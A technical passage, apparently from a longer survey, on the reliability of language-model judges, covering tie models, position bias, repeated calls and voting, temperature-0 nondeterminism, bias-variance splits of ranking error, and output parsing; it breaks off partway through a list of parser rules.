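P(tie) = ν√(π_i π_j) / (π_i + π_j + ν√(π_i π_j))

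The constant ν controls how common ties are, and ν = 0 gives the Bradley–Terry model. With strengths of 4 and 1 and ν = 1, the stronger option wins 4/7 of the time, the weaker one wins 1/7 of the time, and they tie 2/7 of the time. With equal strengths, each result happens 1/3 of the time, so ties become more common as the options get closer in strength.

Among decided comparisons, the stronger option still wins four times as often as the weaker one. Counting each tie as half a win for each option would give them 5/7 and 2/7, a ratio of only 2.5, which would make them look closer than they are. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) contrasts this model with an earlier one by Rao and Kupper (1967), in which ties arise because a judge may not perceive small differences. In the earlier model, the ratio of wins to losses does not stay equal to the ratio of strengths.

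Davidson's model describes a judge's verdicts, and it fits the facts of correctness less well. Let o be a solution's odds of being correct, p / (1 − p). For two independent solutions, the probabilities that only i is correct, that only j is correct and that the two are equal are in the proportions

o_i : o_j : (1 + o_i o_j)

The first two terms match Davidson's model with the odds as strengths, but the tie term is different. If each solution has a 50% chance of being correct, they are both right or both wrong 50% of the time, which requires ν = 2. If each has a 90% chance, this happens 82% of the time, which requires ν to be about 9.1. A single value of ν therefore can't fit both easy and moderately hard problems, even for a judge that makes no mistakes.

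## How the order of presentation changes the judgment

A pairwise prompt has to put one solution first, and the order can decide the verdict. Zheng and colleagues reported this position bias in 2023. That same year, Peiyi Wang and colleagues showed in *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators* that the order of the answers could change which model ranked higher. According to *DIAL* (2026), Lin Shi and colleagues found in 2024 that the effect varies with the judge, the task and the difficulty of the comparison.

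### Three measures

Suppose a judge compares 100 pairs of solutions, each with one correct and one incorrect solution, in both orders and must always pick a winner. It picks the correct solution 80 times when that solution comes first and 60 times when it comes second. The incorrect solution therefore wins 40 times when it comes first.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Share of first-place wins | (80 + 40) / 200 | 60% |
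| Flip rate, the share of pairs whose verdict changes when the solutions trade places | Depends on how the errors overlap | 20% to 60% |
| Accuracy by position of the correct solution | 80 / 100 and 60 / 100 | 80% first, 60% second |

If a judge compares 100 pairs in both orders and makes 20 errors in one order and 40 in the other, its flip rate, the share of pairs on which its verdict changes with the order, can be anywhere from 20% to 60%. It is 20% if the judge also gets those 20 pairs wrong in the other order, and 60% if it gets no pair wrong in both. Measuring the flip rate doesn't require an answer key, unlike measuring accuracy by position.

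The share of first-place wins can miss a strong bias. If a judge always picks the solution shown first on half the pairs and the one shown second on the rest, the share is exactly 50%, even though every verdict flips when the order is swapped. The flip rate detects this bias, but it also includes verdicts that would have changed if the judge had repeated the call in the same order.

The first measure also requires distinguishing an answer's position from the answer itself. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, "A" won most of 50 calls on 72% of questions with GPT-4o-mini as judge and on 59% with GPT-4.1-mini. The paper presents the 72% as a preference for first place, and one table defines A as the response in first place. However, the limitations section identifies A as GPT-4o-mini's answer and B as GPT-4o's, and the order was randomised across calls. If A is a fixed answer, the random order cancels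 most of the position effect, and the 72% mainly shows that the judge preferred GPT-4o-mini's answers. The results for single questions fit this second reading better. On several questions all 50 verdicts were A, so if A meant first place, the judge chose first place every time, whichever answer was there. Neither percentage is therefore good evidence of position bias.

### Measurements on recent judges

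*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges released up to March 2026. The judges ran at temperature 0, with their built-in reasoning switched off or limited. The MT-Bench pairs have human preferences as labels, while the 350 JudgeBench items have labels for correctness. The table shows some of these judges. Its second column shows how far the share of wins for the answer shown first is from 50%, in percentage points, regardless of which position the judge favoured.

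| Judge | MT-Bench: distance from 50% | MT-Bench: flip rate | JudgeBench: flip rate | JudgeBench: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.8 | 3.5% | 2.0% | 96.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.4 | 3.8% | 2.2% | 95.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 8.3 | 11.4% | 10.5% | 81.2% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 1.3 | 13.7% | 19.6% | 69.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.5 | 12.2% | 21.9% | 80.4% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 19.2 | 18.9% | 36.7% | 64.5% |
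| GPT-4o-mini | 4.7 | 12.7% | 38.0% | 67.6% |

The 17 judges tested on both benchmarks had an average flip rate of 9.9% on MT-Bench and 17.3% on JudgeBench. The two most accurate judges flipped on only about 2% of the JudgeBench items. According to Norman and colleagues' summary, earlier studies found flip rates of 25% to 50%.

On a mixed pair, a flip means that one of the two verdicts is wrong, so a flip rate of 38% accounts for 19 percentage points of the average error rate. GPT-4o-mini's error rate on JudgeBench was about 32%, so more than half of its errors were probably on items where it gave the right verdict in the other order. For Claude Opus 4.6, flips account for about 1 percentage point of an error rate of about 4%. These are rough estimates, since the accuracies and flip rates came from separate runs.

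The share of first-place wins can miss flipped verdicts. GPT-5.4-mini's share was almost exactly 50% on MT-Bench, yet 13.7% of its verdicts flipped. The figures in the second column also need caution, because ties may have inflated the distances from 50%. MT-Bench allows ties, and each tie lowers the share of first-place wins without favouring second place. If a judge always picks a winner, the distance can be at most half the flip rate (in the example above, a distance of 10 points requires a flip rate of at least 20%). Qwen 3 8B's distance is larger than its whole flip rate.

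Repeating a call in the same order does not reveal position bias, because a judge that always picked the first solution would give the same verdict every time. Qwen 3 8B had the most repeatable verdicts of the 17 judges on MT-Bench, with a reliability of 0.992 on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement, but it also had the highest flip rate.

The bias is not a fixed property of a model either. Guan and Du measured how often their judges preferred the first solution before any correction for order:

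| Author of the solutions | Judge | AIME | HMMT |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | GPT-5-mini | 32% | 35% |
| Qwen3-8B | GPT-5-mini | 47% | 68% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 43% | 49% |

On HMMT problems, GPT-5-mini favoured the solution shown second when it compared GPT-5.2's solutions and the one shown first when it compared Qwen3-8B's. If Guan and Du counted "no preference" answers in the total, these could account for some of the low shares, but not for a share of 68%. Most of Qwen3-8B's HMMT solutions were wrong, so most pairs probably contained two incorrect solutions, and the bias could be quite different on pairs with one correct and one incorrect solution.

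*BayesJudge* (2026) reports that when Claude Haiku 4.5 compared pairs of summaries in both orders, it chose the same position both times on 795 pairs. On 794 of those, it chose the second position. Norman and colleagues found that on MT-Bench, the same model's share of first-position wins was within about 4 percentage points of 50%. A developer therefore has to measure position bias on the intended task, with solutions from the intended model.

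### What reasoning changes

Norman and colleagues' results may overstate the problem for judges that reason at length. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) tested a small model, Qwen 3 4B, with its reasoning mode on and off, and measured how often its verdict on a RewardBench pair stayed the same when the order of the two answers was swapped.

| Part of RewardBench | Same verdict, no reasoning | Same verdict, reasoning |
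|---|---|---|
| Chat | 95.3% | 95.3% |
| Chat Hard | 72.8% | 80.0% |
| Safety | 88.9% | 93.4% |
| Reasoning (mathematics and code) | 76.4% | 96.4% |

The flip rate on mathematics and code fell from about 24% to 4%, while accuracy rose from 77.1% to 96.1%. A judge that works out which solution is correct should depend little on their order. Jayarao and colleagues sampled at temperatures of 0.7 and 0.6, so chance accounts for some of the flips in both modes, but the improvement on mathematics and code is too large to come from the slightly lower temperature. The paper covers only small models.

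### Evidence from programs and research designs

In the most direct test on code, *CodeJudgeBench*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2025) collected 5,352 pairs of programs, program repairs or unit tests, with one correct and one incorrect item in each pair. They ran 26 judges on the pairs in both orders and did not allow ties. Changing the order could alter accuracy substantially, even for judges that reasoned before answering.

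In *Bias in the Loop*, Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard (2026) added cues to the prompts of code judges, including some that favoured one of the two positions. These position cues raised accuracy when they favoured the correct program and lowered it when they favoured the incorrect one. The order of answers in a benchmark can also inflate a judge's accuracy. One common way of loading RewardBench puts the better answer first in every pair, so a judge that always picked the first answer would score 100%. Norman and colleagues avoided this by randomising the order.

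*Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (2026) reports two accuracy measures, one of which takes the order of presentation into account. The two differed by 8 to 24 percentage points for general-purpose models and by 10 to 45 points for models trained as judges, so training as a judge did not remove the gap. The labels record developers' preferences, not correctness.

*Tampered ML* (2026) examines the reasons behind order-dependent verdicts. Judges compared an original machine-learning research design with a version containing a planted flaw, and they often chose the original in only one of the two orders. Another model then checked the reasons they gave for those correct verdicts. Claude Opus 4.6 identified the planted flaw in 92.0% of these cases and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 75.7%, so most of the correct verdicts were not lucky guesses. In those cases, the judge could find the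 flaw but either missed it or gave it too little weight in the other order.

Even when their verdicts were correct in both orders, several judges stated less confidence and reasoned for longer when the original design came second. A program that accepts only high-confidence verdicts could therefore accept a correct verdict in one order and reject it in the other.

### Random order and both orders

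The simplest remedy is to randomize the order for each call. The verdict on a particular pair may still depend on the order, but neither solution has an advantage on average.

Many designers call the judge model twice, once in each order. Guan and Du keep the verdict if the two calls agree and pick a winner at random if they disagree. In a forced choice between a correct and an incorrect solution, this procedure has exactly the same expected accuracy as one call in random order.

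To prove this, let a₁ be the judge's accuracy when the correct solution comes first and a₂ its accuracy when that solution comes second. Let b be the probability that the judge is right in both orders, and d the probability that it is right in exactly one. A pair that the judge gets right in both orders contributes to both a₁ and a₂, and a pair that it gets right in one order contributes to only one of them, so

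a₁ + a₂ = 2b + d

The two-call procedure succeeds whenever both verdicts are right, and half the time when only one is:

P(correct) = b + d/2 = (a₁ + a₂) / 2

A single call uses each order with probability ½, so its accuracy is also (a₁ + a₂) / 2. The proof does not assume that the two verdicts are independent. If a₁ = 0.8 and a₂ = 0.6, both procedures are right 70% of the time.

The table shows this example first with errors that are independent between the two orders, then with errors that overlap as much as possible.

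| | Independent errors | Overlapping errors |
|---|---|---|
| Right in both orders | 48% | 60% |
| Right only when the correct solution comes first | 32% | 20% |
| Right only when the correct solution comes second | 12% | 0% |
| Wrong in both orders | 8% | 20% |
| Accuracy with random tie-breaking | 48 + 44/2 = 70% | 60 + 20/2 = 70% |
| Share of pairs on which the calls agree | 56% | 80% |
| Accuracy when they agree | 86% | 75% |

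When the two calls return different verdicts, this judge has not settled the question, and the program can send it to a better judge or run more tests. If the better judge is right on 90% of the disagreements, overall accuracy rises to about 88% in the first case and 78% in the second. Agreement between the two calls is weaker evidence that the verdict is right when the errors overlap, because the judge then repeats most of its mistakes in both orders.

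The result also holds for a vote among several judges, as long as the program draws a separate random order for each one. Guan and Du's five-judge votes would therefore probably have been about as accurate with half the calls. Their "no preference" option complicates the comparison. If a judge prefers one solution in one order and has no preference in the other, their rule treats this as a disagreement and assigns the vote at random, which discards the judge's one preference. A single call would have kept that preference half the time and returned "no preference" otherwise.

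When the two orders produce different winners, a program can also average each solution's ratings instead of choosing a winner at random. Suppose a judge gives joint ratings of 9 to solution A and 4 to solution B in one order, and 6 to A and 7 to B in the other. The averages are 7.5 for A and 5.5 for B, so A wins. This is better than choosing at random if larger gaps between ratings tend to come with correct verdicts.

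Treating every disagreement as a tie can discard correct verdicts. *Judging the Judges* (2026) reports that a swap procedure lowered accuracy for this reason by 4 to 13 percentage points on LLMBar, where one response in each pair is clearly better. GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 11.1 points. In the example above, counting disagreements as errors would lower accuracy from 70% to 48% if the errors were independent.

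If a judge doesn't yet reason, having it reason may be a better use of extra computation than calling it a second time. In Jayarao and colleagues' test, reasoning used 2.45 times as much computation on mathematics and code and raised accuracy by 19 points. A second call roughly doubles the computation and, with random tie-breaking, doesn't raise accuracy on average.

*Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) explores using the judge's activations to predict, without a second call, whether swapping the order of the responses would change its verdict.

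### Balanced schedules and statistical corrections

When each solution takes part in several comparisons, random orders can favour some solutions by chance. Suppose a correct solution meets four incorrect ones, and the judge's accuracy is again 0.8 when the correct solution comes first and 0.6 when it comes second. The correct solution wins 3.2 comparisons on average if it always comes first and 2.4 if it always comes second. Random ordering puts it in the same position all four times in one case out of eight. A balanced schedule puts it first twice and second twice, for an average of 2.8 wins. Random orders give the same average over many draws, so balancing only removes the variation caused by random ordering.

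Another approach is to estimate the bias and correct for it, as *DIAL* and *BayesJudge* do with statistical models. A simple version adds a constant c to the Bradley–Terry model:

P(i beats j when i comes first) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(s_i − s_j + c)))

For accuracies of 0.8 and 0.6, the difference in utility between the correct and the incorrect solution is about 0.90, and the position bias c is about 0.49. If this model fits, setting c to zero would raise the judge's average accuracy only from 70% to 71%, because most of its errors come from its limited ability to tell the solutions apart.

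### Order effects in ratings

A judge that rates one solution at a time can't favour the first of two solutions, but the order in which its prompt lists scores or criteria could still affect its rating. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* by having six open-weight models judge the quality of stories, summaries and chat answers, so the results are only indirect evidence about judging correctness.

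In the first experiment, the prompt listed a description of each score from 1 to 5. The researchers used ten orders of this list, so that every score appeared in every position twice. A judge unaffected by the order would choose the score in each position 20% of the time. The table shows three judges' results on summaries.

| Judge | Chose the first score listed | Chose the last score listed |
|---|---|---|
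| GPT-OSS-20B | 27.8% | 16.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 20.3% | 21.1% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 11.5% | 31.4% |

Different judges favored different positions. For five of the six judges, the effect was stronger with nine scores than with five, which is a reason to check for it on a 1–10 scale.

In the second experiment, the researchers used one prompt to get scores on several criteria and varied the order of the criteria. Moving a criterion changed its average score by as much as 0.80 points on the five-point scale. The effect was statistically significant in 58 of 60 tests. Order could also affect separate ratings of a program's correctness, efficiency and style when one prompt covers all three.

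These shifts can change which answer a system selects. When Xu and colleagues compared ten balanced orders of the scores with ten calls in the usual order, the top-rated of four answers differed on 15% to 41% of prompts. Bias may not explain all of these changes, because GPT-OSS-120B showed almost no overall preference for any position, yet its top-rated answer still changed on 21% to 38% of prompts. Some changes may come from breaking ties, since averaging over different orders can separate answers that had equal whole-number scores.

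Using several orders helped mainly when the judge had a strong bias. With the same number of calls, averaging over balanced orders matched human scores better than a fixed order did in 8 of 12 comparisons. Random orders did about as well as balanced ones. For the judges that benefited, three orders gave about two-thirds of the improvement that ten gave, and five gave about 85%.

Changing the prompt was less effective. Telling the judge to ignore the order of the scores barely changed the effect. Describing the scores in running text instead of a list made the effect about 20% stronger, while adding two worked examples, one at each end of the scale, reduced it by about a third.

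## Greedy decoding, repeated calls and what averaging can fix

A judge that samples its tokens can give different verdicts on the same prompt. Developers often use greedy decoding because it avoids this and because a single call costs much less than a vote over several calls.

### What greedy decoding returns

Greedy decoding follows a single line of reasoning, and its verdict may differ from the one most sampled calls reach. In this invented example, solution B is correct, and the judge can start its reasoning in three ways.

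| How the judge starts | Chance of this start | Then picks A | Then picks B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substitutes the final answers | 40% | 90% | 10% |
| Solves the problem again | 30% | 20% | 80% |
| Looks for missing cases | 30% | 10% | 90% |

On every call, greedy decoding takes the most probable start, substitution, and then wrongly picks A. Sampled calls pick A with probability 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.45, so they pick B, the correct solution, 55% of the time. With other probabilities, greedy decoding could be right where most sampled calls are wrong. Schroeder and Wood-Doughty argue more generally in *Can You Trust LLM Judgments?* (2024) that deterministic settings make a judge more consistent, but a single output can still be misleading.

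This difference disappears if the judge outputs its verdict immediately, without reasoning. The most probable token is then the verdict that sampled calls would return most often, so one greedy call gives the same result as a vote over a very large number of samples.

### Why temperature 0 can still give different answers

Computers round the results of their calculations, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the total. In an example from an OpenAI forum post about *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0 because rounding removes the 0.1, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. Differences inside a language model are usually far smaller. But if two tokens have almost equal probabilities, a tiny difference can change which is more probable, and all the text that follows may change too.

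*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 post from the AI company Thinking Machines, explains why this happens on hosted models. A provider's server processes many users' requests together in batches, and batch size can affect the order of the additions. According to the passage that Willison (2025) quotes, the main cause of the variation is that server load, and therefore batch size, keeps changing. A developer using a hosted judge can't control that load. The variation occurs on CPUs as well as GPUs.

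Some models don't accept a temperature of 0. Spörer (2026), in *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?*, reports that the reasoning model Kimi K2.6 rejects requests that use it. Spörer was testing the model's answers to financial questions, but anyone using it as a judge through the same interface would face the same restriction.

The same model name may also refer to different versions at different times. Spörer ran the same 2,967 questions twice under one undated DeepSeek model name and got different answers to 1,527 of them. The provider's logs did not show which version answered in each run. Sampling could explain many of the differences, because both runs used the default temperature.

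### How often repeated verdicts change

Abel Yagubyan measured this variation in *The Coin Flip Judge?* (June 2026). The study used 29 tasks from ten categories, including mathematics, coding, writing and ethics. Each task had one answer from GPT-4o-mini and one from GPT-4o, chosen to be close in quality. Two judges, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, compared each pair 50 times at temperature 1, with the order of the answers randomised for each call. They could answer A, B or tie. The prompt asked about overall quality and helpfulness as well as correctness, so the results are only indirect evidence about judging correctness.

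Here the flip rate is the share of calls that differ from the judge's most common verdict. If a judge picks A 35 times and B 15 times, its flip rate is 30%. This differs from the share of verdicts that change when the two solutions swap positions.

| | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4.1-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Average flip rate, temperature 1 | 13.3% | 13.9% |
| Median flip rate, temperature 1 | 4% | 6% |
| Highest flip rate, temperature 1 | 46% | 56% |
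| Tasks with a flip rate above 20% | 8 of 29 | 8 of 29 |
| Average flip rate, temperature 0 | 2.8% | 7.9% |

Flip rates varied widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. In the per-task results, all 50 verdicts agreed on 11 tasks for GPT-4o-mini and 14 for GPT-4.1-mini. On the three mathematics tasks, flip rates were 0%, 46% and 14% for GPT-4o-mini and 18%, 0% and 42% for GPT-4.1-mini, so the two judges were least consistent on different mathematics tasks. The 56% flip rate was possible because the judge had three options, and its most common verdict, a tie, came up in only 44% of calls.

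Each judge also rated every answer alone 50 times on a 1–10 scale, and ratings of the same answer varied too, with a standard deviation of about 0.6 points. The difference between two single ratings would then have a standard deviation of about 0.85, so a one-point lead based on one rating per answer is weak evidence. Averaging nine independent ratings of each answer would cut these standard deviations to about 0.2 for each average and 0.28 for the difference.

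To find out how many votes a stable verdict needs, Yagubyan repeatedly drew smaller sets of calls from the original 50 and compared each set's majority verdict with the majority verdict of all 50.

| Tasks | Votes for 90% agreement with the 50-call verdict | Votes for 95% agreement |
|---|---|---|
| All | 3 | 11 |
| Flip rate below 10% | 1 | 3 |
| Flip rate of 10% or more | 15 | More than 50 |

A single call agreed with the 50-call verdict 86.6% of the time. Starting with a few calls per task and adding more only when they disagree is better than using 11 votes on every task. Eleven votes are more than the stable tasks need and still too few for the unstable ones.

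These figures measure agreement with the judge's own usual verdict, which may be wrong. Yagubyan calculates that a 100-question benchmark judged once per question would produce about 14 incorrect outcomes, but the data show only that about 14 verdicts would differ from the judge's usual ones.

### Could random order explain the remaining flips?

Yagubyan attributes the flips that remain at temperature 0 to batching and rounding in the provider's system. But the temperature test repeated the main comparison, in which the order of the answers was random. Even a deterministic judge would change its verdict between calls if the order decided which answer it picked.

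The temperature test used ten calls per task. If a random order entirely determines the verdict, the less common verdict appears an average of 3.8 times in ten calls, a flip rate of about 38%. GPT-4.1-mini's verdicts varied on 7 of the 29 tasks. If order were the only cause in all seven, the average flip rate over the 29 tasks would be 7 × 38% / 29, or about 9%, close to the measured 7.9%. For GPT-4o-mini, two such tasks would give 2.6%, and the measured rate was 2.8%.

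The prompt makes this explanation more plausible because it required the judge to return exactly one label. The judge therefore wrote no long reasoning in which small rounding differences could build up, and rounding could change the verdict only if two labels had almost the same probability. A test with the order fixed would settle the question, but the study doesn't include one.

The temperature test also exaggerates the improvement slightly, because flip rates tend to be lower with fewer calls. A verdict that depends entirely on a random order has an average flip rate of 44% over 50 calls and 38% over ten.

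Norman and colleagues provide evidence on both causes. They repeated their prompts three to five times at temperature 0, with stored responses disabled. The table compares their JudgeBench results with the order-swap flip rates given earlier. The middle column is an estimate. With three runs, if one differs from the other two, two of the three pairs disagree, so disagreement between runs is twice the share of runs outside the majority. With five runs, it is 1.5 to 2 times that share.

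| Judge | Runs outside the majority | Two identical calls disagree (estimate) | Verdict changes when the order is swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 2% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.4% | 3% | 2.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.4% | 7% | 10.5% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.7% | 13% | 19.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6.1% | 9–12% | 38.0% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 1.3% | 2–3% | 36.7% |

Verdicts change between identical calls at temperature 0, so order alone can't explain every judge's flips. For Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, swapping the order changed the verdict about as often as repeating the call would have, so their few flips may not be due to position bias. For GPT-4o-mini and Qwen 3 8B, swapping the order changed the verdict far more often than repeating the call did.

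### Other tests of temperature

In their review of earlier research, Norman and colleagues report that judges repeated their verdict more than 95% of the time at temperature 0 but sometimes only 70% of the time at temperature 1. In one study they cite, Haldar and Hockenmaier's *Rating Roulette* (2025), judges rated summaries and chat conversations, and their ratings agreed poorly across repeated runs of the same prompt.

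In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025), temperature made little difference to how often a judge's two verdicts conflicted when it compared the same pair of answers in both orders. The test used two Qwen judges and answers to general questions. In the harder set, one model had written all the answers to each question, as in best-of-N selection.

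| Judge, harder set | Temperature 0.1 | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 37.9% | 37.9% | 37.9% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 40.5% | 40.9% | 41.5% |

If random sampling had caused many of these conflicts, they should have become more common as the temperature rose. In a separate test, Feng and colleagues collected 20 verdicts on each of 800 pairs and estimated that a single verdict matches the judge's most common verdict on the same pair at least 97% of the time. Lowering the temperature would therefore remove little of the inconsistency in their data. Most of it seems to come from the order of the answers.

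Average scores can also stay stable when individual scores don't. In *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features*, Bohacek, Jain and colleagues (2026) had a judge score how strongly responses flattered or deferred to the user. The judge's average scores tracked the intended level of sycophancy equally well at each of three temperatures, with a rank correlation of about 0.88, although the variance of repeated scores for the same response grew about tenfold. Averaging over many responses largely cancels this noise, but it helps best-of-N selection less, because that depends on the scores of a few individual solutions.

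### Splitting ranking errors into bias and variance

Repeating a call helps only with errors that the judge doesn't make consistently. Buvanesh and colleagues measure how much of a judge's ranking error is of this kind. For a pair with one correct and one incorrect solution, let Z be 1 if the judge gives the incorrect solution an equal or higher score, and 0 otherwise. Let p be the probability that Z is 1.

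The variance of any quantity is its average square minus the square of its average, so

E[Z²] = (E[Z])² + Var(Z)

Z is always 0 or 1, so Z² = Z and the left side is just p. On the right, (E[Z])² is p² and the variance is therefore p − p², which gives

p = p² + p(1 − p)

A perfect judge would always have Z = 0. Z averages p, so its squared bias is p² and its variance is p(1 − p). The averages of these two terms over all pairs of one correct and one incorrect solution add up to the judge's expected ranking error.

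| Chance of ranking the pair wrongly | Squared bias | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| 30% | 0.09 | 0.21 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 60% | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| 90% | 0.81 | 0.09 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 0 |

When the judge always makes the same error, the variance is zero. A judge with perfectly repeatable verdicts can therefore have a large ranking error that is due entirely to bias.

The researchers estimate p by repeating the whole scoring procedure 20 times. Squaring the measured error rate p̂ overestimates the squared bias, because chance fluctuations raise the average of a square. They therefore subtract p̂(1 − p̂)/19 from p̂² and add the same amount to the variance. If 6 of 20 rankings are wrong, the squared bias is 0.09 − 0.21/19, or about 0.079, and the variance is about 0.221, so the two still add up to the measured error rate of 0.30.

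### When voting helps and when it hurts

Suppose a judge has probability q of ranking a pair correctly on each independent call. A majority of 11 votes is correct when at least six are correct:

P(majority correct) = Σ_{k=6}^{11} C(11, k) · q^k · (1 − q)^(11−k)

C(11, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the 11 votes are correct. The table shows the result for a pair the judge usually gets right and one it usually gets wrong.

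| | Right 70% of the time | Right 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, one call | 70% | 40% |
| Accuracy, 11 votes | 92% | 25% |
| Squared bias, one call | 0.09 | 0.36 |
| Squared bias, 11 votes | 0.006 | 0.57 |
| Variance, one call | 0.21 | 0.24 |
| Variance, 11 votes | 0.07 | 0.19 |

Voting makes the judge's usual verdict more likely to win, whether or not it is correct. Variance falls in both columns, but bias falls only when the judge is right more often than not. This is why measured bias can decrease at first as a system makes more calls. Buvanesh and colleagues give the same explanation for averaged ratings. More calls make the solution with the higher average rating more likely to come out ahead, even when that solution is incorrect.

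More votes can therefore lower overall accuracy. Suppose half of all pairs are like those in the first column and half are like those in the second.

| Votes per pair | 1 | 11 | 51 | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 55% | 58% | 54% | 50% |

The first 11 votes help because they correct errors on the easier pairs faster than they add errors on the harder ones. After that, accuracy on the easier pairs can't rise much further, while accuracy on the harder ones keeps falling towards zero. A judge that is usually right on a larger share of pairs would benefit from more votes, so a developer needs to test the judge on problems with known answers to find a suitable number.

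Averaging ratings and voting on verdicts can also give different results. An incorrect solution may win most single comparisons but sometimes get a very low rating, and only the average reflects how low that rating is.

Repeated votes also help only if they can vary. Yagubyan recommends at least ten calls at temperature 0, with the two answers in random order, and cites the finding that 11 votes are needed, but that finding comes from calls at temperature 1. At temperature 0, a judge with repeatable verdicts can return at most two different verdicts, one for each order, so ten calls would provide little more information than two.

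Repeated calls with one prompt also can't remove errors caused by the prompt itself. In a smaller test on ten tasks, Yagubyan tried a second prompt, and the majority verdict changed in 5 of 20 cases. Yagubyan describes the prompts as equivalent in meaning, but only the second told the judge to think step by step, so the changes may come from reasoning as well as wording.

### How much error is left after many calls

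Buvanesh and colleagues had two small models, Qwen3.5-4B and GPT-OSS-20B, each judge their own solutions to mathematics, programming and puzzle problems. They tracked bias and variance over 20 rounds of scoring. In each round, the judge rated every solution once, in random groups of four.

Between the tenth and twentieth rounds, variance fell by 19% to 28%, while squared bias changed by at most 8%. By the twentieth round, bias already made up 66% to 87% of the ranking error. To estimate what would happen with many more rounds, the researchers fitted the variance after M rounds to the curve

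Var(M) = a + b/√M

Doubling the number of rounds shrinks the second term by about 29%, so even large increases in computation bring modest gains. As M grows, only a remains. Based on a and the squared bias measured after 20 rounds, bias would make up an estimated 91% to 99% of the remaining error.

The range is an extrapolation that assumes the bias stays at its round-20 level. But the curve fits the measured variances closely, and the figures up to round 20 already show the same pattern. Most of the remaining errors were on pairs that the judge consistently ranked in the wrong order.

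The researchers also tested a much stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, on the command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1. It made eight attempts at each task and judged summaries of them in groups of four. Its selection accuracy levelled off about 9 percentage points below pass@8. Variance kept falling with more calls, but some bias remained. Part of that bias could come from the summaries, since a judge can't find an error that the summary leaves out.

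### Using a different model as the judge

A model that keeps making the same mistake when judging its own solutions might be corrected by a different judge. Buvanesh and colleagues tested this by having several judges score Qwen3.5-4B's solutions for 20 rounds.

| | Qwen3.5-4B judges itself | GPT-OSS-20B judges |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking error, HMMT mathematics | 0.17 | 0.07 |
| Correct solution selected, HMMT mathematics | 67.6% | 75.0% |
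| Ranking error, LiveCodeBench | 0.23 | 0.13 |
| Correct solution selected, LiveCodeBench | 57.0% | 71.6% |

GPT-OSS-20B is also the more capable model, so the improvement need not come from its being different. Qwen3.5-9B, a larger model from the same family as the model that wrote the solutions, also reduced bias and selected correct solutions more often, which suggests that capability accounts for at least part of the gain. A model may also favour its own solutions. The researchers suggest that this preference would appear as bias in their measurements, but this experiment doesn't isolate it.

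The comparison with Gemma-4-E4B better isolates the difference between judges, because its squared bias on LiveCodeBench (0.17) was almost the same as Qwen3.5-4B's (0.18). The two judges still disagreed on 13.9% of pairs. Qwen alone ranked the correct solution higher on 6.2% of pairs, and Gemma alone did so on 7.7%.

These figures also show how much a second judge of similar ability could help. Qwen's ranking error was about 23%, so both judges must have been wrong on about 15% of pairs. If their errors had been independent, both would have been wrong on only about 5%. A perfect rule for settling their disagreements could lower the error to about 15%, but settling them by coin toss would leave it at about 22%.

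In Yagubyan's data, the majority verdicts of GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini agreed on only 22 of 29 tasks, so even a stable verdict from 50 calls often depended on the choice of judge. The choice may matter less when the judge has a reference answer. Spörer had other models regrade 100 answers that a judge had graded against known correct answers, and their grades matched the judge's 89% to 94% of the time.

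## When the judge's output cannot be read

Repeated calls, votes and averages all depend on the parser, the part of the program that finds the rating or verdict in each output. A strict parser accepts only the format specified in the prompt, while a lenient one also searches the rest of the text. *SLMJury* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) describes a lenient parser for scores from 1 to 5. The table applies it to a 1–10 scale, using invented outputs from a judge that should end each one with "Rating:" and a whole number.

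| Failure | End of the output | Strict parser | Lenient parser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut off at the token limit | 5 × 20 = 100, 3 × 30 = 90, 2 × 45 | Nothing | 2 |
| Label missing | I would give this a 9. | Nothing | 9 |
| Several numbers | Rating: 8, or perhaps 5 | Nothing | 8 |
| Score out of range | Step 3 is wrong. Rating: 0 | Nothing | 3 |
| Refusal | I can't evaluate this content. | Nothing | Nothing |
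| Rating contradicts the reasoning | The total is 280, not 295. Rating: 10 | 10 | 10 |

Neither parser notices the contradiction in the last row, because the format is perfect.

Verdicts fail in similar ways. *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (Biskupski and Kleber, 2026) reports that several judges answered "somewhat_similar" when the prompt allowed only "similar" and "not_similar". A judge may also copy out the list of options without choosing one. The parser in *PRIMEAPE* (2026) rejects such lists, along with missing, ambiguous or conflicting verdicts and any output longer than 10,000 characters. It never infers a verdict from the judge's reasoning.

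### How a lenient parser invents a score

Laddha and colleagues' parser looks for a score in five places, in this order:

1. the last number in a box, the usual format for final answers in mathematics
2. the last number in bold
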